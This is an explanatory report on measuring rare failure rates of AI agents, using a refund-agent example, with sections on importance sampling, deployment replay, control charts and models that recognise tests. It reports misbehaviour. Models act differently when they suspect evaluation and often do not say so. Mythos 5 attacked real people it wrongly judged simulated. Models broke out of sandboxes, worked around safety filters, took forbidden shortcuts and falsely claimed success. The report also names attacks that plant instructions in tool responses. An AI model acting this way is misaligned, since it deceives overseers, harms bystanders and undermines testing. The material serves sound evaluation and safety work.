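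*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the errors in these forecasts. Chance affects which ten queries rank at the top, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true tail may also curve away from the line in either direction. If a rare, risky kind of query is missing from the test, the forecast is too low, and no forecaster can correct this if the common queries contain no information about the rare ones.

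Forecasts can be too low for prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

One method changes the model instead of the forecaster. At each training step, it randomly splits a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, fits the forecast line to the test set, and measures how far the line misses the highest scores in the deployment set. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to reduce the miss. This training could make the forecast more accurate by making the model more dangerous. In one run without protection against this,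 the forecast improved while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a score.

In the main experiment, a small model held a secret password and users tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that the model had not trained on, the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training reduced it by a factor of less than 6, although it cut the risk of a leak about as much. In a simulated maze with traps, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, which was no better than training the agent to do well. On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies, and a gentler version reduced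 the error by a factor of about 3.

The largest model trained in the study had 8 billion parameters. A more basic limit is that the training prompts included the rare attacks, so the model could learn to handle them. If the retailer knew about customers who share a name and address, it could train its agent on such cases, but it could also test the agent on them directly. The training is most useful to a company that has one large collection of cases and later needs many forecasts from small collections.

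### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling starts from an altered agent that fails more often. Testers run it, record the failures, and give each one a weight:

weight = probability of this run under the real agent ÷ probability of this run under the altered agent

estimated failure rate = total weight of the failed runs ÷ number of runs

A run's probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, so testers can calculate the weight exactly.

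Suppose that on one particular case the real agent pays a stranger once in a million runs. It does so in two ways, and the altered agent makes each of them 100,000 times as common:

| Error | Real agent | Altered agent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks another customer with the same name | 0.8 per million | 8% | 0.00001 |
| Copies the wrong card reference | 0.2 per million | 2% | 0.00001 |

In 1,000 runs, the altered agent fails about 100 times. Their weights add up to 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in a million. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need roughly 100 million runs to be as precise.

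The result depends on how evenly the altered agent exaggerates each kind of failure. Suppose it copies the wrong card reference 20% of the time but picks the wrong customer only once in 100,000 runs. The weights are then 0.000001 and 0.08. In 99% of experiments with 1,000 runs, the testers would see only copying errors, about 200 of them, and would estimate 0.2 failures per million, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the others, the wrong customer would turn up once, and the estimate would jump to about 80 per million. The method is correct on average over many experiments, but the retailer will run only one. It would usually see about 200 failures with identical weights and no sign that the main cause was missing.

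### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the idea to inputs. They studied tiny models with one to four layers, run at temperature zero so that only the input was random. The inputs were random token strings of eight types, such as English words or fragments of Python code. A "failure" meant that the model produced a particular next token, which had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

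Their importance sampling favoured inputs that pushed the model towards the chosen token. They compared it with extrapolation from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. One version of extrapolation splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 samples yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. This treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find actual inputs that cause the failure, and if it finds none, its estimate is zero whatever the true failure rate.

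Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. If an agent overpays by at least $2 in one refund out of 100, by at least $20 in one out of 100 of those, and by at least $2,000 in one out of 100 of those, then it overpays by $2,000 in one refund out of a million:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

At each level, testers discard the samples that fall short, copy the ones that got through, and vary the copies slightly before the next level, so they never have to wait for a one-in-a-million event. The method needs a score that rises as failure gets closer. Overpayments have such a score, but a refund paid to a stranger doesn't, because there are no degrees of paying the wrong person.

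*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the activations of Wu and Hilton's models. The score was how far the chosen token led or trailed its strongest competitor. Because the method works on activations, it rarely returns zero, but it may count activations that no real text could produce.

They also asked how to decide which estimator is best. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate by

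loss = r − ln(r) − 1, where r = true probability ÷ estimate

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's replacement loss stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

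That setting can change which method performs best. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting came first on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations came first because it tends to overestimate. A retailer deciding whether to deploy an agent that could accidentally pay strangers might prefer the overestimate, while one choosing which of 50 possible faults to fix would want the more accurate figure. The "true" values used as the reference are uncertain too. At a failure rate of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion runs contain only about four failures, so the reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%.

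### Altering the model

When the input is fixed and the output is random, testers have to alter the model. Angell and colleagues do this with activation steering. They average the model's activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, subtract the safe average from the unsafe one, and add the result to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more common. To keep the importance weights stable, they can blend the altered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the questions and use the same altered model for every question.

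With 1,000 samples per question, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, but 10,000 plain samples are too few to confirm those.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict accurately how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given level of risk. But the split was random, so nearly every unseen question was probably a rewording of one in the 30%.

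Steering requires examples of the failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this requirement by training the altered model. The tester defines the failure and chooses a stand-in that the model can be trained on, such as the probability of issuing a delete command. In each round, the altered model writes a batch of texts, and training adjusts the model to raise the stand-in's value. A penalty limits how far its token probabilities move from the original model's, and the penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven. After 300 rounds, the tester stops training, draws new texts and reweights them.

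Yang and colleagues chose failures whose true probability they could work out, such as a particular token appearing in the next 50 tokens. They calculated each probability by adding up the probability that the original model gave the token at each step of ordinary runs, so even a run without the token contributed to the result. Their 319 events included some as rare as 1 in a billion. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion.

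The table shows how many runs on GPT-2 Small are needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The compute savings take into account the compute used to train the altered model.

| Event | Probability | Plain runs | Runs with Iterative Unalignment | Saving in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
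| "the", "was", "people" | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| "a", "the", "king" | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| One rare token in 50 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |

For single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the average saving in compute was over 800-fold at every length and level of accuracy shown. For common events, the training takes more compute than it saves. The break-even point for the word sequences is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. If refunds behaved the same way, plain sampling would take less compute to check the retailer's target for serious errors, and the new method would take less to check the target for severe ones.

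Events that can happen in many ways are harder to estimate. When three words could appear in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold. These events were also more common than the single tokens, which accounts for some of the difference. The method needed about four times as many runs on Gemma 2 as on GPT-2 for single tokens of similar rarity.

### Long runs and unstable weights

The longest texts in these experiments had 50 tokens, while the refund agent generates about 4,000 per case. The weight of a run is a product with one factor per token, so small differences accumulate. If the altered and original models' probabilities typically differ by a fraction *d* per token, and the differences are independent, then

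useful share of the runs ≈ e^(−L × d²)

where *L* is the number of tokens. With a typical difference of 5%, 1,000 runs of 50 tokens are worth about 880 equally weighted ones. At 4,000 tokens, 1,000 runs are worth less than one, because a single run with an enormous weight decides the result. The difference would have to be about 1% per token for two-thirds of the runs to remain useful.

Altering only part of a run helps, since tokens from the original model contribute a factor of exactly 1 to the weight. The retailer could limit the alteration to the step where its agent chooses which customer's card to pay. Tool responses don't affect the weight if the tools behave the same way for the original and altered agents. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations in which a second model plays the user. It likewise includes only the first model's turns, but they haven't tested it.

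*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples from the unaltered model and, partway through the texts, shifts the remaining effort to those that seem most likely to end in failure. This is similar to multilevel splitting, so it also depends on recognising when a run is heading towards failure.

### What the retailer could do

Steering and Iterative Unalignment both require access to the model's weights, which a retailer that rents its model from a large laboratory doesn't have. The retailer could ask the laboratory to run the analysis, or use a method designed for models that outsiders can only query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, which raises the severity threshold in stages. The paper also notes that OpenAI's simulation of real use loses resolution for sufficiently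 rare behaviours.

If the provider discloses token probabilities, the retailer could use the method that Yang and colleagues used to find their true values. Each time the agent is about to pay, the retailer would record the total probability of all the wrong amounts. A run in which the correct amount has a probability of 99.9999% would then count as one-millionth of a failure. This works best if the agent has not yet settled on an amount when it writes the payment call. An agent that reasons at length usually has, so the recorded probability will be close to 0 or 1, and the retailer will learn little more from it than from the payment itself.

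All of these methods need an exact definition of the failure, and importance sampling is also distorted by the judge's mistakes. Suppose the retailer uses the language-model judge from earlier, which wrongly flags 0.5% of correct refunds. A correct refund is about as likely under the altered agent as under the real one, so it has a weight of around 1. At that weight, one false flag in 1,000 runs would add about 1,000 per million to an estimate that should be 1 per million. The retailer needs a check that almost never raises a false alarm, such as a program that compares the card that received the refund with the card on the order.

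The altered agent should also make only simulated payments. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

The failed runs may be more useful to the retailer than the estimate. Yang and colleagues suggest that their search can reveal how a failure happens, because it favours the routes to failure that the original model is most likely to take. If the altered agent keeps mixing up customers who have the same name, engineers can add a check for that. The check would be useful even if the estimated rate were off by a factor of ten.

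## Whether a rate measured in tests holds in use

An agent's failure rate depends on the cases it gets, so tests can give the wrong rate even when testers run enough of them and judge every one correctly. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.002% of ordinary refunds wrong and 0.2% of unusual ones, such as returned gifts or orders that arrived in several parcels. Its overall rate is then

overall failure rate = Σ (share of cases of each kind × failure rate on that kind)

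| Share of unusual cases | Wrong refunds per 10,000 | Wrong refunds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | 30 |
| 4% | 1.0 | 50 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 109 |

The agent meets its target of 1 failure in 10,000 actions when 2% of cases are unusual. If that share rises to 10%, as it might in the weeks after Christmas, its failure rate is more than double the target, even though nobody has changed the agent.

An agent's operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in use and how often each occurs. This includes anything that affects failures, such as the products, the customers' wording and how often the payment service is down. A vendor could truthfully advertise 0.6 wrong refunds per 10,000 based on one shop's cases, and a furniture shop that bought the same agent could still get 2.2.

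### Testing each kind of case separately

If the retailer knows which cases are unusual, it can test more of them than a random sample would include and then correct for the oversampling, a method called stratified testing with reweighting. A random sample of 30,000 refunds would contain about 600 unusual ones, with perhaps one failure among them. If the retailer instead tests 6,000 unusual refunds and 24,000 ordinary ones, it should see about 12 failures among the unusual refunds and probably none among the ordinary ones.

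Dividing 12 by 30,000 gives 4 in 10,000, which is far too high because the test has ten times the usual share of unusual cases. Weighting each group by its share in real use gives

0.02 × 12 ÷ 6,000 + 0.98 × 0 ÷ 24,000 = 0.4 in 10,000

When the profile changes, the retailer can put in the new shares without running more tests. It also has 12 failures to learn from. But the estimate is below the true 0.6 because ordinary refunds fail so rarely that none failed in 24,000 tests. Those tests rule out only failure rates above about 1.25 in 10,000, so the retailer still can't be confident that the agent meets its target.

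A retailer that can't predict its profile can look for a bound that holds for every plausible one. Suppose it expects between 2% and 10% of cases to be unusual. If an agent has no failures in 29,400 ordinary refunds and 3,000 unusual ones, the retailer can be 95% confident that the agent's overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 anywhere in that range. This test takes only 8% more trials than the simplest test for a single profile. The agent in the example would almost certainly fail this test, and should, because it misses the target when 10% of cases are unusual.

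Such a bound requires more tests when there are many kinds of case. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that any safety claim must state the tasks and conditions it covers, and points out that dividing a fixed number of tests among more groups leaves fewer in each. If the retailer split 30,000 clean tests evenly among 50 kinds of refund, it could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 200 for each kind.

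Reweighting also can't help with situations that no test contained, because there are no results to reweight. Suppose the retailer starts selling other companies' goods, with different returns policies, and these goods account for 1% of refunds. If the agent gets one in a hundred of those refunds wrong, these errors alone will equal all the failures the target allows.

### Replaying real conversations

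Testing on real cases avoids guessing which kinds of case matter. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the next model write the reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They used the share of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with the rate after release.

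Across 60 forecasts covering three releases, the forecast rates correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and were generally within a factor of two to five of them. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

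When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. It came closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, partly because many of the rates had barely changed.

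To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. This guaranteed that the profile was correct, but the largest errors remained, mostly because the test software differed from the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

Misbehaviour rates in real use typically varied more during one model's period of use than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. Williams and colleagues suspect that the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts, but a retailer that replayed only November's refunds would have no Christmas returns in its test.

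For the refund agent, the target is 10 wrong refunds per 100,000. If replay forecasts 6 and could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 18, so replay can't show whether the agent meets the target. It is better for checking whether a new version is much worse than the old one. A retailer with no logs could start from conversations collected elsewhere. Forecasts from the public WildChat collection were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, though both figures are for chat rather than for agents that use tools.

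Agents are harder to replay because the results of their tool calls, 20 of them in a refund case, depend on the records at the time, and an untested agent shouldn't make real payments. To replay coding sessions from OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues had a model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. When another model had to choose which of two sessions was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have those aids, the other model picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

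The retailer could do something similar by saving each order's records when a case opens and connecting the agent to a dummy payment service. The customer's side is harder to reproduce, because the messages in an old log answer the old agent's questions. If the new agent asks for a photo of the damage, someone or something has to invent the reply.

Replaying a million conversations will probably not reveal a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias, as in the stratified test above, but this too works only if the old conversations include the situations in which the new model fails.

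### Releasing the agent in stages

Testing on live cases requires no simulation. The retailer could give the new agent a random 1% of its refunds, about 14 a day, and leave the rest to the old system. The selection has to be random because staff would tend to pick easy cases.

A pilot run from March to May would still contain no Christmas returns. Jones and colleagues similarly note that beta tests can partly correct for a mismatch between test queries and real ones, but not for changes over time. Because the pilot is small, it would also include only about 25 unusual cases among about 1,250 refunds. Even if the agent handled all 25 without a failure, that would rule out only failure rates above about 11% on such cases. Staged release limits the damage from a bad agent, but it can't replace the tests of unusual cases.

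### Models that recognise tests

A test with exactly the right mix of refunds can still differ from real use if the agent can tell that it is a test. Models are now good at this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Models don't always mention such suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

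Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A model asked to look for signs of a test may notice more of them than a model busy with a task, but the similar figures for real and replayed conversations strongly support using replay.

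Recognition weakens the step from a test rate to a rate in use because the model's suspicion becomes part of the profile. Suppose the refund agent suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 5% of real ones. It gets 0.5 refunds in 10,000 wrong when it suspects a test and 5 in 10,000 when it doesn't:

rate in tests = 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 5 ≈ 0.7 in 10,000

rate in use = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 5 ≈ 4.8 in 10,000

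The agent would pass the test and then make about 240 wrong refunds a year. The retailer could correct for this by reweighting the test results, but only if it knew in which cases the agent suspected it was being tested, and if there were enough cases in which the agent didn't.

These numbers are invented, and for the refund agent they may be too pessimistic. Knowing about a test doesn't help an agent that misunderstands the returns policy. Recognizing a test should matter most for failures the agent could choose to avoid, such as skipping a tedious check or working around a rule.

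Some evidence suggests that this kind of behaviour does change when models think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment covered a single setting over a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) likewise reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

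Developers have published little about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior in their safety tests. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity in transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2. It linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of them, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they knew they were being tested.

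A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning.

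In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A refund agent that mistook a real customer for a test might likewise be careless with real money. Recognizing a test can therefore make the measured rate higher or lower than the true rate, so the retailer can't simply add a safety margin and assume that the true rate lies below it.

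### Sandbox figures and rates in use

Some published test results look like failure rates in use but have a different denominator. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a program. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

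The 3.1% figure for Mythos 5.2 is a share of test scenarios, each of which can contain many actions, and Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox. It therefore doesn't show how often the model's actions break out of containment in use. Estimating that rate would require knowing how often real tasks offer a similar opportunity. If one task in 1,000 did, and the model behaved as it did in the test, there would be 31 such failures per million tasks. If one task in 100,000 did, there would be about 0.3 per million.

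The comparison between models is more useful than the figures themselves. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large and probably reflects some real improvement. But suspicion of being tested also appears more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and this may account for part of the drop.

When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). Comparing this figure with the 3.1% doesn't show how much worse models behave in tests, because the model, the behaviour and the unit all differ. The figure also includes only what the monitoring caught. Even at a rate of 0.01%, the refund agent would have 1,000 such incidents a year if it produced one response for each of its 10 million tool calls.

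### Adversaries choose the inputs

A fixed failure rate makes sense if cases arrive more or less at random. But thieves try different messages on the refund agent until one works, and then they use it again.

Suppose a certain odd phrase makes the agent ignore the returns policy and pay. If honest customers use it by chance once in 10 million cases, it causes one wrong refund every 20 years, and no affordable test would find it. If someone then posts the phrase online and 1,000 people use it in a week, the retailer makes as many wrong refunds that week as it was willing to tolerate in 20 years. Total refunds rise by only about 10%, which a busy retailer might not notice.

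One could call this a change in the operational profile. The retailer might forecast Christmas returns from past traffic, but it can't forecast this change that way, because the share of messages that contain the phrase depends on whether the phrase works. An agent that is easy to cheat will attract more cheats, so its own failures make its profile worse.

Singh shows that more demanding tests can't always ensure that a measured failure rate will hold in use. Suppose an attacker can tamper with what an agent sees, for example by planting instructions in a tool's response, but waits until testers have approved the agent. Until then the agent behaves exactly as it would with no attacker, so no test before approval, however long, can reveal the threat. The expected harm depends on how much the attack raises the failure rate and how long the agent then runs without inspection.

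This argument assumes that the attacker can see when approval happens and still has access afterwards, and that nobody withdraws the approval. A thief can usually tell when a shop's refund agent has gone live. The retailer has more control over the other conditions, because it can keep inspecting the agent's work after approval and be ready to switch it off. In Singh's experiments, continued monitoring reduced violations, but the agents also completed fewer tasks because the monitor stopped some of them.

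Limiting what a successful attack can achieve is usually more practical than estimating how often attacks will succeed. The retailer could use an ordinary program to hold every refund for a returned item until the warehouse has scanned the parcel, whatever the customer wrote to the agent. For attacks the program can't block, the retailer could hire people to try to cheat the agent and record how many hours they needed. This would show whether cheating the agent takes an expert a week or anyone could do it in ten minutes, though it wouldn't give the retailer a failure rate.

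### Records gathered under human review

Many companies will first use an agent with people checking its work. Anthropic's study of tool calls suggests that much of the existing experience with agents comes from supervised ones.

When a reviewer checks an agent's actions before they take effect, a clean record reflects the work of both. Suppose a reviewer approves each refund before it is sent, and none of the 30,000 refunds sent turns out to be wrong. At 95% confidence, the agent and reviewer together let through at most 1 wrong refund in 10,000. But if the reviewer catches 90% of errors, the agent alone could be getting 1 refund in 1,000 wrong. If managers dropped the review because of the clean record, then at 500,000 refunds a year they could get 500 wrong refunds instead of 50.

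The retailer can avoid part of this mistake by saving what the agent proposed before anyone changed it. Each correction then counts as a failure by the agent, unless the reviewer was wrong. Cases that staff take over halfway through have no outcome for the agent, and leaving them out will make its record look better if staff step in mainly when a conversation is going badly.

Staff can also select the cases before the agent starts. If the agent passes all unusual refunds to people, its record contains only ordinary ones, and its failure rate is 0.2 in 10,000. A manager might see that low rate and let the agent handle every refund. The rate would then rise to 0.6 in 10,000 if 2% of refunds were unusual, and to 2.2 if 10% were.

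To find out how the agent performs alone, the retailer has to let it work alone on some cases. The retailer could skip review for a random tenth of all refunds, including unusual ones, and audit them after payment. That would produce 30,000 unreviewed refunds in about seven months. If the agent's true error rate were one in 1,000, about 30 of those refunds would be wrong, at a cost of $6,000.

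## Monitoring the rate in deployment with control charts

An agent that averages one wrong refund a week will, by chance, make three or more in about four weeks a year. A manager who sees such a week can't tell from the count alone whether the agent has got worse. Manufacturers use control charts for this problem, and some statisticians now recommend them for language models.

### Common and special causes

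Walter Shewhart, who invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s, distinguished two sources of variation. Common causes are always present and make even a stable process vary from day to day. Special causes, also called assignable causes, are changes that someone could find and remove. For the refund agent, the random choice of tokens and the ordinary mix of customers are common causes, while a reworded instruction or a replaced model is a special cause. The terms are confusing because a common-cause failure, in which a single fault such as a misread clause spoils 500 refunds, would normally appear on a chart as a special cause.

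A p-chart plots the share of failures in each batch of trials, with a limit on either side of the average. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the formula:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the average failure rate and *n* is the number of trials in the batch. The square root is the standard error, often called sigma, so these are three-sigma limits. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, explain that at most about 11% of a stable process's results can fall outside such limits, whatever their distribution. If the results follow a bell curve, about 0.3% do.

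A result outside the limits suggests a special cause. Results inside the limits are a reason to leave the process alone, because adjusting it in response to ordinary variation tends to make its output worse. W. Edwards Deming, who promoted Shewhart's methods, called such adjustments "tampering."

### Eight sessions with one agent

One developer had an agent log in to a practice website and counted the runs in which it failed but reported success. The agent usually failed by logging in correctly and then clicking the "Logout" link. The code, the prompt and the model stayed the same over eight sessions:

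| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 20 |
| Upper limit | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The rates run from 10% to 60%, and the developer concluded that the underlying rate was moving. But the agent failed in 34 of 89 runs, or 38%, and every session is within the limits for a constant rate of 38%. A chi-squared test compares the sessions all at once:

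χ² = Σ (failures − np)² ÷ (np(1 − p)) ≈ 7.6

With eight sessions and one estimated rate, the test has 7 degrees of freedom, so a constant rate would give a value of about 7 on average. Chance would produce at least this much variation 37% of the time. The gap between the highest and lowest results can't shrink as sessions accumulate, so the widening spread the developer noticed isn't evidence that the rate changed.

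People tamper in situations like this. If the developer had rewritten the prompt after the fifth session, the drop from six failures to four would have looked like proof that the new prompt worked.

The data don't prove that the rate was constant, because sessions of ten runs can reveal only very large changes. A session exceeds the upper limit only if at least nine of its ten runs fail. If the true rate had risen to 60%, fewer than 5% of sessions would have exceeded the limit.

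The developer created one special cause by adding three decoy links at the top of the page, which moved the "Logout" link from first place to fourth. The agent then had no failures in 26 runs. The lower control limit for 26 runs is about 10%, and at a 38% failure rate, only about one in 270,000 sets of 26 runs would have no failures.

### A daily tracker of Claude Code

Marginlab, an independent company, runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 50 tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark every day and publishes the pass rate. In January 2026 its baseline was 58%. The three-sigma limits for one day are therefore

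58% ± 3 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 50) ≈ 37% and 79%

A week of 350 runs narrows the three-sigma control limits to 50% and 66%. Marginlab uses looser criteria than three sigma. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker later treated a change as significant at the 95% level if it exceeded 13.8 percentage points in a day, 4.8 in a week or 2.3 in four weeks. A stable agent would exceed the daily threshold by chance about once every 20 days.

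Suppose the true pass rate falls from 58% to 54%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 95% level, the tracker needs

n = ((1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42) + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46)) ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 1,200 runs

which takes 24 days.

In late January the tracker reported a significant drop of about 4 points over the previous month. A member of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the agent's scaffold on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. The fault probably explains only part of the drop. The tracker's graph began on 8 January, so it covered about three weeks, and a three-day fault would have to cut the pass rate to about 30% on those days to lower the average by 4 points. Critics noted that the daily intervals nearly always included the baseline, so a fall that large is unlikely.

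The drop may have been partly due to chance. One critic pointed out that the tracker treated the baseline as exact, although it was also an estimate. With about 1,050 runs, a drop must exceed 3 points to be significant against an exact baseline, but 4.2 points against a baseline estimated from the same number of runs.

One of the creators of SWE-bench, the older benchmark, thought much of the movement could be noise and suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. The tracker's developer agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful, and estimated that running 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. At that rate, the suggested test would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

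Comparisons without control limits are worse. In April 2026 a benchmark company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. VentureBeat reported a critic's objection that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell by only about two points.

### Three changes in April

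Many users had been complaining about Claude Code by then, and some of their complaints were correct. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes that did not alter the model's weights. The last column estimates what a chart of 50 benchmark tasks a day could have shown.

| Change | In force | What the chart could show |
|---|---|---|
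| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | A fall of about 3.4 points or more by the end |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing, unless the benchmark also left sessions idle |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Nothing in four days, since a 3-point fall takes about 43 days to detect |

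At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that staff were using different builds from the public and that the evaluations were too narrow. Anthropic discovered the effect of the third change by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

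Marginlab's tracker didn't reveal the problems either. On 6 April, while the first two changes were still in force, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal". Noise may not be the only reason. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) suggests that because Claude often recovers from a bad step, the pass rate can hold steady while long sessions fill up with small mistakes that a person has to correct.

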